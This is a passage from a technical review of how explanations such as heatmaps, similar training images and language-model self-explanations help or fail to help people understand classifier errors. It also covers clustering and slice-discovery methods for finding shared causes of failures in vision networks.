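- *Foxes.* A standard ImageNet classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Colin and colleagues chose this scenario to represent the task of understanding failures.

The table gives the average accuracy of people's predictions over the three rounds. An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no explanation.

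| What people saw while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| IG | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |

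Heatmaps clearly helped with huskies and wolves. Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points over no explanation, a third more correct predictions. Several methods also helped with leaves, but none helped with foxes, where Grad-CAM had the lowest average.

Heatmaps helped people predict the network's output for the husky and wolf images, even though half of those images were also misclassified, so heatmaps can be useful for failures as well as successes. The scenarios differed in what people had to learn. A heatmap can show that the network looks at the snow, because that rule is about location, but it can't show properties such as the shape of the ears, which may be needed to tell a kit fox from a red fox.

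Colin and colleagues tested three possible explanations for why heatmaps failed on the foxes, and only the similarity of the marked regions fit. The more alike the regions for the two categories looked, the less the heatmaps helped, and for the foxes the similarity was high with every method. Faithfulness, measured by erasure, did not explain the failure, and in the other two scenarios some of the methods that scored best for faithfulness were among the least useful to people. The visual complexity of the heatmaps didn't explain the failure either. The evidence for similarity is a correlation across three scenarios, so other differences between them could be responsible. But it fits Shen and Huang's result for look-alike categories and supports their suggestion that the format is at fault.

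Heatmaps helped people spot the network's reliance on snow but made it harder to guess errors like "shower curtain", perhaps because the two studies set very different tasks. In the husky and wolf study, a single rule about the background covered all the images, and participants had 15 examples to learn it from. Shen and Huang's workers had to explain each photograph separately. A heatmap spread over tiles and a bathtub might show them that the network used the room, but it would not point to a shower curtain, because the photograph had none.

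A misread 5 that looks like a 9 is more like the foxes than the wolves, so naming a property might help people more than a heatmap would. Colin and colleagues did not test explanations that name properties. They cite an experiment with artificial images in which explanations based on named concepts did not help people identify the features a model relied on, so higher-level explanations do not always help.

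In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether heatmaps can help reveal that an output is wrong. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and also tested them at two others, in the United States and Vietnam. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the relevant part of the chest, then added this measure to an error detector that already used the network's confidence. The detector's score was how often it ranked a random error as more likely to be wrong than a random correct output, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Over 303,768 decisions per network, the heatmaps never raised this score by more than 0.011. With one of the networks, concentrated heatmaps were associated with correct outputs at one hospital and with errors at another. A radiologist might notice something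 in a heatmap that this measure doesn't capture, but the result gives hospitals little reason to treat a sensible-looking heatmap as evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### Similar examples make an error seem less wrong

Another way to explain an error is to show training images that resemble the failing input. If a network classifies a 6 as a 0, for example, the explanation might be three training images labelled 0 that look rather like 6s. These images suggest where the network could have learned the mistake, without marking any pixels or naming a property.

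*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people saw digits with a classifier's outputs and rated how correct each output was, from 1 to 5. Half also saw the three most similar training images as an explanation, while the rest saw three unrelated digits. The similar images raised the average rating of wrong outputs from 1.62 to 1.82 in the first experiment and from 1.24 to 1.40 in the second. They did not reliably change the ratings of correct outputs, and they did not affect how much people trusted the classifier overall. An earlier study by Kenny, Quinn and Keane found the same pattern.

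The effect is small, and people still regarded the errors as errors. They may have understood how the network came to confuse the digits. They may instead have become more forgiving, which would be a drawback for anyone whose job is to catch mistakes. Participants didn't have to predict further errors, so the ratings can't show which happened.

Ratings also rose with the number of errors people saw. Wrong outputs scored 1.23 on average when 3 per cent of the outputs were wrong, but 1.93 when 30 per cent were. This difference is more than three times the effect of the explanations. It may be partly due to the particular digits used, because 3 per cent of 30 digits is a single error, which may have been unusually blatant. Trust was lower when people had seen more errors.

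Almost anyone can tell a 6 from a 0, so familiar digits are a poor model for tasks such as reading medical scans. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, therefore had 96 English speakers judge both familiar digits and those of Kannada, a language spoken in southern India. Before each set, participants saw a typical example of every digit. The classifier mislabelled 9 of the 21 items in each set, and every item came with three similar training images.

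| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs that people recognised as right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating of wrong outputs (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness rating of explanations for wrong outputs (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

People missed more than half of the errors on Kannada digits, yet they rated the explanations for those errors at least as helpful as the ones for familiar digits. Finding an explanation helpful is therefore a poor sign that someone has caught the error. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people identify errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment can't show this because everyone saw the examples, so there was no comparison group.

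### Predicting a language model's answers

Recent studies have mostly moved from image classifiers to language models, which can explain their answers in words. These explanations are easy to read, but they are justifications for an answer and may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a prediction test with 28 volunteers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer to it, then predicted how the 2023 model would answer a related question. In one pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second was whether it could outrun a sports car. Participants saw only the model's answer in the first phase, and also saw its explanation in the second.

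Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700. Confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the accuracy gain as modest but conclude that explanations help people understand the model. However, the two-point gain could easily be due to chance, and people who become much more confident without becoming much more accurate may be worse off.

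Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped some people by giving them a rule that also applied to the new question, such as the existence of a free school lunch programme. Others had nothing to extrapolate from because their question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. In a few cases, a convincing detail led people to abandon a correct guess.

### Noticing a language model's errors

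In practice, users more often need to know whether an answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, along with a language model's answers, half of which were right. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources.

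*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations, and half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model generates before its answer.

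| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
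| | Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both studies, explanations that gave reasons only for the answer made people accept right answers more often and did not help them notice wrong ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people caught 21.8 per cent of wrong answers without an explanation and 17.2 per cent with one. With sources but no explanation, they caught 31.8 per cent.

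Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their study it was 47.3 per cent with no explanation and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the other four groups, because explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones. These figures contradict their claim that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increase false trust. The advantage of giving arguments on both sides is uncertain, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers and a drop from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent could easily be due to chance.

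An explanation can expose an error if it contains something a reader can check. In one of Kim and colleagues' questions, the model wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts the share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this, and people relied on these answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation.

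Format affects how easily people find such mistakes. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to check step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems. Students judged 73.5 per cent of the solutions correctly when they read plain text and 85.6 per cent when they saw the steps as an interactive diagram. But nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90 per cent. How often students identified the faulty step is more informative, and this rose from 66.1 per cent with text to 85.2 per cent with the diagram. These students were checking the explanation itself, and any error was visible in one of its steps, whereas a heatmap may not show why an image classifier misread a 5.

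People can also check an answer against outside evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use a language model's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents on which the verdict was based. People used wrong verdicts 35.5 per cent of the time with no explanation, 39.5 per cent with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1 per cent with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. These differences were not statistically significant. Explanations did make people less likely to open both documents, which they did 83 per cent of the time without an explanation and 55 to 57 per cent with one.

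## Grouping failures by shared cause in vehicle-vision networks

A network that works out where a driver is looking misclassified 5,371 of the 132,630 simulated eyes in its test set. Engineers can't study that many failures one at a time. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg, working with the car-sensor company IEE, have developed methods that sort failing images into clusters, so that engineers only have to explain each cluster.

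Their experiments also come closer to testing causes than the 2023 comparison did. Zohdinasab and colleagues could only compare groupings with each other, because nobody knew why the network had misread each 5. A simulator records the settings behind every image, such as the angle of the head, so the Luxembourg researchers could check clusters against settings that seemed likely to cause failures. Later they deliberately made the network fail on some images.

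### Clustering by heatmap

Fahmy and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, HUDD (Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs), in 2020. It assumes that failures with the same cause produce similar heatmaps. HUDD's heatmaps score neurons inside the network instead of pixels, because inner layers tend to filter out irrelevant details such as the background.

The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the network's score for the class it chose and passes this score backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what they contributed:

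$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w^+_{ik}}{\sum_j a_j w^+_{jk}} R_k$$

Here Rₖ is the relevance of neuron k in the upper layer, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i in the lower layer, and w⁺ᵢₖ is the weight of the connection between them, with negative weights counted as zero. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two lower neurons, their shares of its relevance are 0.6 and 0.2. If a lower neuron feeds several upper neurons, its total relevance is the sum of its shares from each.

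Sundararajan and colleagues criticised LRP because it can give different scores to two networks that always produce the same output. This matters less for HUDD, which only compares images within a single network.

To compare two failing images, HUDD rescales a layer's scores to between 0 and 1 and calculates the Euclidean distance between the two heatmaps. It then applies hierarchical clustering. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds the least variance. HUDD stops merging at the point where more clusters would not be much tighter. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

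This rule may favour small layers. In AlexNet, which the gaze network is based on, one layer's heatmap has 43,264 scores and another's has 4,096. If individual scores typically differed by the same amount in both layers, distances in the larger layer would be about three times as large, even with equally good clusters.

The clusters for the gaze network suggested several problems. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the eye was looking close to the border between two directions. One cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, which the network could never get right because none of its eight outputs meant "straight ahead". It labelled some of these eyes "top centre" and others "top left", so an engineer who grouped failures by the network's wrong output would have separated them. More training images might help with borderline directions, but eyes that look straight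 ahead require a ninth output.

HUDD uses heatmaps to sort the images into clusters, so engineers don't need to look at the heatmaps themselves. A person then looks for a trait that the images in a cluster share, which gives a high-level explanation built from the heatmaps' low-level scores.

### Clustering by appearance

*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) replaced the heatmaps with general visual features. Its method, SAFE, runs each failing image through VGG-16, a separate network already trained on ImageNet, to get 512 numbers per image. Principal component analysis then reduces these to 256 by keeping the directions in which the images vary most. Finally, the clustering algorithm DBSCAN groups images in regions where many lie close together. These regions can have any shape, and isolated images are left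 out as noise.

SAFE needs only the images that the failing network got wrong, so it can be used by companies that buy a network and can't inspect its internals. It is also faster. Extracting features for the gaze network took about three minutes, while generating HUDD's heatmaps took 65 minutes.

The disadvantage of SAFE is that it uses no information about what the network relied on. If two very different networks failed on the same images, SAFE would produce the same clusters for both. A feature map has this limitation too, and it also requires someone to choose the properties in advance, which SAFE does not.

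### Checking clusters against suspected causes

To compare the methods, the researchers listed "unsafe values" of the simulator settings. These included the borders between output classes, extreme head angles and positions where the eyelid hides most of the pupil. A cluster counted as explanatory if it met two conditions for at least one of these settings. The first concerns how much less the setting varies within the cluster than among all failing images:

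$$\text{variance reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance within the cluster}}{\text{variance among all failing images}}$$

This had to exceed 50 per cent. The second condition was that the cluster's average be close to an unsafe value.

Suppose the gaze angles of all failing images have a standard deviation of 100 degrees, and those in one cluster have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. The variances are 10,000 and 25, so the cluster's variance is 99.75 per cent lower. If the cluster's average is 110 degrees, it lies in the "top centre" range, which runs from 67.5 to 112.5 degrees. An average is "close" to a border if it is within a quarter of the range's width, or 11.25 degrees. This average is 2.5 degrees from the border, so the cluster is explanatory.

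An unsafe value counted as covered if at least one cluster met both conditions for it. SAFE's figures are medians over ten trained versions of each network. HUDD was too slow to repeat, so its figures come from one run.

| Network | Clusters, HUDD | Clusters, SAFE | Explanatory, HUDD | Explanatory, SAFE | Unsafe values covered, HUDD | Unsafe values covered, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 16 | 25 | 86% | 86% | 71% | 92% |
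| Eye closure | 14 | 26 | 57% | 100% | 50% | 64% |
| Head pose | 17 | 24 | 88% | 90% | 60% | 80% |

SAFE clearly leads HUDD in explanatory clusters only for eye closure. HUDD's six unexplained clusters for that network contained narrow, almond-shaped eyes or partly hidden pupils, which the simulator settings did not capture. HUDD's two unexplained head-pose clusters showed people with visible white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Fahmy and colleagues suspect the teeth confused the network because they stand out in greyscale. A cluster can therefore fail the test even when a person can immediately see what its images share.

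SAFE also produced more clusters, which gave it more chances to cover each unsafe value. It covered three more of the 14 values for gaze, two more of 14 for eye closure and two more of ten for head pose. The values that SAFE missed for eye closure were all gaze angles, which shouldn't matter much to a network that only decides whether an eye is open. Both methods covered every value of the two settings that the researchers considered most relevant to that network.

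A bigger problem is that the test is easy to pass. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 29 per cent, from 100 degrees to 71 in the example. The second condition is also lenient. Each range has an unsafe value at both ends, and a quarter of its width counts as close to each, so half of all possible gaze angles qualify. The head-pose test uses two angles, and a cluster only has to pass on one. A cluster that was narrow in both angles but centred at random would pass about 75 per cent of the time, which is not far below the scores of 88 and 90 per cent. Neither paper reports scores for random clusters or for clusters of images that the network classified correctly.

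The comparison also can't show whether the features or the clustering algorithm made the difference, since SAFE changes both.

### Five images per cluster

These scores come from simulator settings, but engineers have to recognise the shared trait by eye. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to do this with SAFE's clusters. Each student saw five random images from one cluster, ten from another and fifteen from a third. For each set, they ticked what the images had in common from a list of descriptions such as "The eyes are abnormally open", and could choose several or "None of the above".

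With five images, 89 per cent of the students identified the right trait, compared with 84 per cent with ten and 74 per cent with fifteen. The researchers suggest that larger samples take more effort and are more likely to include an image that doesn't fit, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The 89 per cent represents 17 of 19 people, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, at roughly 67 to 99 per cent.

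If five images are enough, an engineer could review the gaze network's 25 clusters by looking at about 125 images, or roughly 2 per cent of the failures. But the students had an easier task because the right description was on their list, while an engineer would have to think of it. The study also defined the right answer as the unsafe value that matched the cluster, so it shows that people can spot a shared trait, not that the trait caused the failures. The students did not look at five images from random groupings, so it is unclear how often they would have found a trait that wasn't typical of the cluster.

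### Turning clusters into rules

People can also miss part of a cause. If a network fails when the head is turned and the light comes from a certain angle, an engineer may notice only the turned head. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with SEDE, which describes each cluster by a rule about simulator settings.

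SEDE starts with HUDD's clusters of real photographs. These have no simulator settings, so SEDE searches for settings that produce similar images. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varies the settings and keeps the images whose heatmaps fall within the cluster. SEDE then searches for similar images on which the network fails, and for near matches that it gets right. Finally, a rule-learning algorithm called PART finds the settings that separate the failures from the correct outputs.

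In an example from the paper, the simplified rule is that the network fails if the head points up by more than 10 degrees and is either turned to one side by more than 50.34 degrees, or turned by at least 13.34 degrees and tilted by more than 60 degrees. Safety standards require an estimate of how often drivers hold their heads like this, which an engineer can make from the rule but not from a folder of images.

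Some conditions in a rule may not matter. PART leaves out any setting that has the same range in failures and correct outputs, but SEDE adds it back using the range found among the failures. SEDE added the upward angle in the example this way, so the angle describes the failures, but the comparison doesn't show that it contributes to them.

HUDD found 31 clusters across three networks, two for head pose and one for facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. SEDE could generate matching images for 27 of them. It found no failing images for one of those 27, possibly because the failures involved jewellery, which the simulator can't draw. That left 26 rules.

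Fahmy and colleagues then generated 500 new images for each rule and ran the network on them. Accuracy was significantly lower than on random simulated images for 25 of the 26 rules. For one head-pose network, accuracy was 87 per cent on random images and between 6.2 and 79.8 per cent on images that matched a rule. The rules therefore predict failures on new images, which is stronger evidence than a person finding an explanation plausible. But the network still got about four in five images right for the weakest of those rules. All the test images were simulated, so the results don't show how well the rules predict failures on real photographs.

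### Retraining on the suspected causes

If removing a root cause removes the failures, retraining a network on images with the suspected cause should make it more accurate. SEDE's developers tested this on real photographs. They retrained each network with images that matched SEDE's rules, images that HUDD selected as close to its clusters, or the same number of random simulated images.

| Network | Before retraining | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
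|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial landmarks | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head pose, simpler simulator | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head pose, more realistic simulator | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

SEDE's images improved all three networks, while the other images made two of them worse. This is good evidence that the rules describe something relevant to the real failures. But the test photographs for the two head-pose networks all showed the same person, and one can't tell from overall accuracy whether the failures in a particular cluster disappeared.

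Accuracy gains from retraining are weaker evidence that the clusters from HUDD and SAFE are useful, because extra images help even when chosen at random. In the SAFE study, the head-pose network's accuracy rose from 44.1 to 66.3 per cent after retraining on randomly selected images, to 68.1 per cent with HUDD and to 69.6 per cent with SAFE. Most of the improvement therefore came from more training images of new faces.

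### Making images fail on purpose

It is hard to prove that a cluster of natural failures shares a cause, because people may disagree about whether, for example, the images are badly lit. In their 2023 evaluation, Attaoui and colleagues therefore took images that a network had classified correctly and altered them until it failed, so they knew that the alterations had caused the failures.

The researchers used nine alterations. Four covered part of a driver's face with a hand, a mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses. Four affected the whole image by adding noise, blurring it, darkening it or shrinking it onto a black background. The last placed an everyday object, such as a handbag or a washing machine, on the back seat of a car. They added some natural failures to each set, then tried to recover the injected causes with 99 combinations of methods, which they call pipelines.

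Each pipeline combined one of eleven sources of features, one of three clustering algorithms, and at most one of two techniques for reducing the number of features. Eight sources were pretrained networks, four in their original form and four with extra training on the vehicle images. Another was an autoencoder. The other two were LRP heatmaps, one of the pixels and one of the inner layer that HUDD selects, so 18 of the 99 pipelines used heatmaps.

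The main measure was purity, the largest share of a cluster's images that have the same injected cause:

$$P_C = \max_f \frac{C_f}{|C|}$$

Here |C| is the number of images in the cluster and C_f is the number with cause f. A cluster with 17 masked faces, two darkened faces and one natural failure has a purity of 0.85. A cause counts as covered if it accounts for most of the images in at least one cluster, so this cluster covers the mask. The calculation excludes clusters that contain only natural failures.

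The best pipelines had an average purity of 94.3 per cent and covered 96.7 per cent of the causes. They also performed well when some causes accounted for less than 10 per cent of the failures. The top combination used features from a pretrained network, DBSCAN, and UMAP, which compresses the features to two dimensions and is designed to keep similar images close together. Grouping failures by appearance therefore again worked better than grouping them by heatmap, this time in an evaluation that tried the same clustering algorithms with both.

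These scores are too high to be due to chance. The gaze failures fell into five groups of equal size, four with injected causes and one of natural failures, so a large random cluster would have a purity of little more than 20 per cent. But purity doesn't penalise a method for splitting one cause across several clusters. If a method spread the masked faces over ten clusters, each could be perfectly pure, and an engineer would have to work out ten times that masks are a problem.

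### From masks and blur to natural causes

Injected causes are much easier to see than many natural ones. People and networks trained on millions of photographs can both tell a dark image from a blurred one. For four of the six networks in the evaluation, the only injected causes were noise, blur, darkness and shrinking, which change how the whole image looks. This favors methods that cluster images by appearance.

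Natural causes can be much subtler than the injected ones. A shadow might change how a network processes the shape of a nose, but only at certain combinations of light and head angle. For the digit classifier, an appearance-based method could separate blurred 5s from dark ones and still scatter the 5s with a nearly closed upper part across different groups. Heatmaps might do better in such cases because they depend on what the network used, but the injected causes can't test this. The objects on the back seat are more realistic because they simulate a gap in the training data, but they are also easy to see.

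Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that they can't accurately assess the pipelines on natural failures, and they rank the methods only by injected causes. But for three networks, they counted how many natural failures lay close to each suspected unsafe value. These counts also help interpret the earlier comparison between HUDD and SAFE.

For the gaze network, the suspicion about borders looks justified. About 89 per cent of its failures lay close to a border between two directions, compared with only half of all gaze angles, which the simulator sampled evenly. For head pose, however, no failures in this set lay close to the extreme vertical angle of −88 degrees, so there were none for either method to find. The earlier comparison still counted this angle as one that both methods missed, and SAFE's developers suggested that images with extreme angles were hard to cluster. The listed unsafe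 values were reasonable guesses, so covering 100 per cent of them was not necessarily the right target.

The number of clusters is not a reliable count of causes. SAFE put faces with a hidden right eye and faces with a hidden left eye in separate clusters. This could help an engineer decide what images to collect, but a single gap in the training data might explain both clusters. The count also depends on the method, since SAFE found 25 clusters for the gaze network and HUDD found 16. This is a problem for CAFD, in which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues count each cluster as one fault.

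CAFD uses named concepts, which could give engineers a readable description of a cluster even without a simulator. As with a feature map, though, the description would leave out teeth or jewellery if nobody had thought to include them.

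## Whether people describe correctly where a model fails

An engineer's description of a cluster's shared trait can fit every image in the cluster and still be wrong about the network. Suppose an engineer looks at a cluster of photographs and concludes that a car's camera system misses stop signs in snow. The company might send a team to photograph snowy roads, or delay the launch in cold regions. Both would be wasted effort if the system recognises stop signs just as well in snow as in other weather.

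Researchers call a group of inputs a "slice" if the inputs have something in common and the model does worse on them than average. Slice discovery algorithms look for such groups in data labeled only with the right answer, not with details such as weather or background. They return sets of images, and a person then describes each set. The description is a hypothesis about all images of that kind, most of which the person has not seen.

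*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people's descriptions of where a model fails were correct, whereas earlier evaluations mostly tested whether people could find a description at all.

### How Domino and PlaneSpot form groups

Johnson and colleagues compared two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot. Both represent each image as a list of numbers, with similar images close together, and add information about the model's errors. Both then fit a mixture model, which treats the data as overlapping clusters and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each cluster.

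Domino represents each image with numbers from CLIP, a separate network that learned to match images with captions. It combines these with the model's outputs and the correct answers, then returns the groups of images where the outputs and answers differ most. PlaneSpot instead uses numbers from the last hidden layer of the model under test, combined with the model's confidence. It ranks groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. For example, a group with 30 errors among 40 images scores 22.5 and ranks above one with 9 errors among 10 images, which scores 8.1.

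Domino, like SAFE, represents the images using a separate network, while PlaneSpot, like HUDD, uses the inner layers of the failing network.

### Checking 180 descriptions

The model in the experiment detected objects in everyday photographs. Johnson and colleagues chose five categories (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) and counted an error whenever the model failed to detect an object in the photograph. For each category, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of errors, for 60 groups in total. The random sets represent what an engineer would see by looking through a folder of mistakes.

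The 15 participants were computer science students with some machine learning experience. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, participants looked at 20 images with the errors marked, wrote one description that covered as many images as possible, and selected the images that matched it. Three people described each slice, giving 180 descriptions.

A description counted as correct if the model did much worse on matching images than on the category as a whole. The performance gap is

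$$\mathrm{Gap}(f,\Phi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} 1(f(x)=y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\Phi|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \Phi} 1(f(x)=y)$$

Here D is the set of all images in the category, and Φ is the set of those that match the description. The expression 1(f(x) = y) is 1 if the model f gives the right output for image x and 0 otherwise, so the two terms are the model's accuracy on D and on Φ. Johnson and colleagues required a gap of more than 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

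The instructions for participants included an example in which the model found the tennis racket in 86.6 per cent of photographs with people and 41.2 per cent of those without. If a fifth of the photographs had no people, overall accuracy would be 77.5 per cent, which is 36.3 points above the accuracy on photographs without people, so "tennis rackets without people" would count as correct. If three-fifths had no people, overall accuracy would be 59.4 per cent and the gap would be 18.2 points, so the same description would count as wrong, even though the model was just as bad at those photographs. The measure therefore favours descriptions of small groups.

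The researchers had CLIP rank the test images by similarity to each of the 180 descriptions, because finding every matching photograph would have taken too long. For each description, they looked through the 80 closest images and kept up to 40 that actually matched. They assessed 136 descriptions and dropped the rest, for which they had found fewer than 15 matching images.

CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, which are easier for the model. The model found the broccoli in 88 per cent of the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58 per cent of all broccoli images. The main analysis therefore used the 100 closest images to represent the category. This choice can change whether a group of images counts as a failure. If the model's accuracy on "broccoli in a stew" were 60 per cent, it would be 28 points below its accuracy on the 100 closest images but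 slightly above its accuracy on all broccoli images.

Johnson and colleagues repeated the analysis in two other ways, both comparing selected images with the whole category. The first used the same matching images, and the second used images that fitted the description better than they fitted the category name.

| What participants saw | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | Correct, main analysis | Correct, compared with whole category | Correct, with different image search |
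|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All three | – | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino came first and random errors last in every analysis. In the main analysis, only the difference between these two was statistically significant. PlaneSpot's lead over random errors was significant at almost none of the thresholds the researchers tried. The significance tests also treated the descriptions as independent, although each participant wrote 12 and each slice received three, so the published p-values somewhat overstate the evidence.

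The ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. Between 53 and 89 per cent of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, depending on how the researchers checked them. It is also unclear how many descriptions would be correct by luck. Someone who had seen no errors might guess that small or half-hidden objects are hard to detect, and would often be right. The 35 per cent figure for random errors may partly reflect such guesses.

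### A description can fit the group and still be wrong

Participants found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors, and their descriptions fitted more of the images. But descriptions that fitted more images were no more likely to be correct. The correlation between the number of fitting images and the performance gap was 0.08. Among descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60 per cent were correct, compared with 61 per cent of all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices. The analysis included fewer than 90 descriptions, so a weak relationship is possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

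The reason may be that the algorithms look for errors. The model found the giraffe in 83 per cent of all giraffe photographs. Suppose that 200 of the giraffe photographs show a giraffe next to trees, and that the model misses 34 of those giraffes, the same 17 per cent as overall. An algorithm could return 20 of the 200 photographs, including 18 of the misses. A participant would see 20 giraffes next to trees and an accuracy of 10 per cent. "Giraffes next to trees" would describe the slice perfectly, but the performance gap would be zero.

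A group of misread 5s can mislead an engineer in the same way. Even if all 20 digits lean to the right, the engineer still needs to know how often the network misreads right-leaning 5s in general. Several participants in the study asked for this kind of information, and one wanted to retrieve other images to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should let people check a description immediately and search for images that contradict it.

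Participants also described the same slice differently. All three wrote equivalent descriptions for only 10 of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. For one of these, all three thought the model had trouble with broccoli on pizza. Two of the three agreed on 18 slices, and all three differed on the remaining 12. These counts use a lenient standard, which treated two descriptions as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were. For 22 of the 48 equivalent pairs, only one annotator thought so.

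When participants disagree about a slice, they may all be right, since a model can do badly on two overlapping groups. Their disagreement does show that a slice alone doesn't explain a failure. Participants also had to name a single trait. In a pilot study without this rule, they often combined two, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal", so some slices may mix several problems. Even a correct description doesn't identify a cause. For example, the model might miss rackets in photographs without people because those photographs are darker, and testing this would require changing the photographs.

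### What practitioners could explain

The participants in this experiment were students who saw only images. In two other studies, working practitioners received more information, including explanations of what the network relied on.

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a tool that describes failures with a small decision tree. The tree predicts whether the classifier will get an image wrong based on how strongly certain features are present in it. The features come from a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because people can interpret such a network's features more easily. But the features have no names, so an engineer decides what each one represents by looking at the images where it is strongest, heatmaps that show where it responds, and altered images that exaggerate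 it.

For photographs of purses, the tree split the images by a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. The classifier was wrong on 31 per cent of all purses and on 42 per cent of those where the feature was weak. This gap of 11 points is well below the 20-point threshold, so "purses without a buckle" would have counted as a wrong description in the 2023 experiment. An engineer might still find the description useful, because the purses where the feature was weak made up nearly half of the total and 64 per cent of the errors, and the error rate for the other purses was only about 21 per cent.

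Singla and colleagues asked 14 machine learning practitioners at Microsoft to use Barlow on two categories each. All could describe the features for at least one category, and 10 could for both. The others had trouble with features that combined several things, such as sky and wires, or wanted to see more examples. One participant noticed that a feature for seat belts looked like a "hair detector". Most participants planned to collect more training data, and they generally rated the tool highly.

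The researchers did not check the descriptions on new photographs, and nobody carried out the planned repairs. The tree's error rates were measured on images where a certain feature is weak. If an engineer thinks that a feature detects buckles when it detects shiny metal, they will attach a correct error rate to the wrong description. The first category was also easy, because the researchers had chosen it from those whose features crowd workers found easy to describe.

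In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology trained a network to recognise ten species of bird from a deliberately flawed set of photographs. Every Gila woodpecker in the set appeared with a cactus, and no other species did. All the pine grosbeaks were red males, so the set included no yellow females. Because the researchers had planted these problems themselves, they could check whether people described them correctly.

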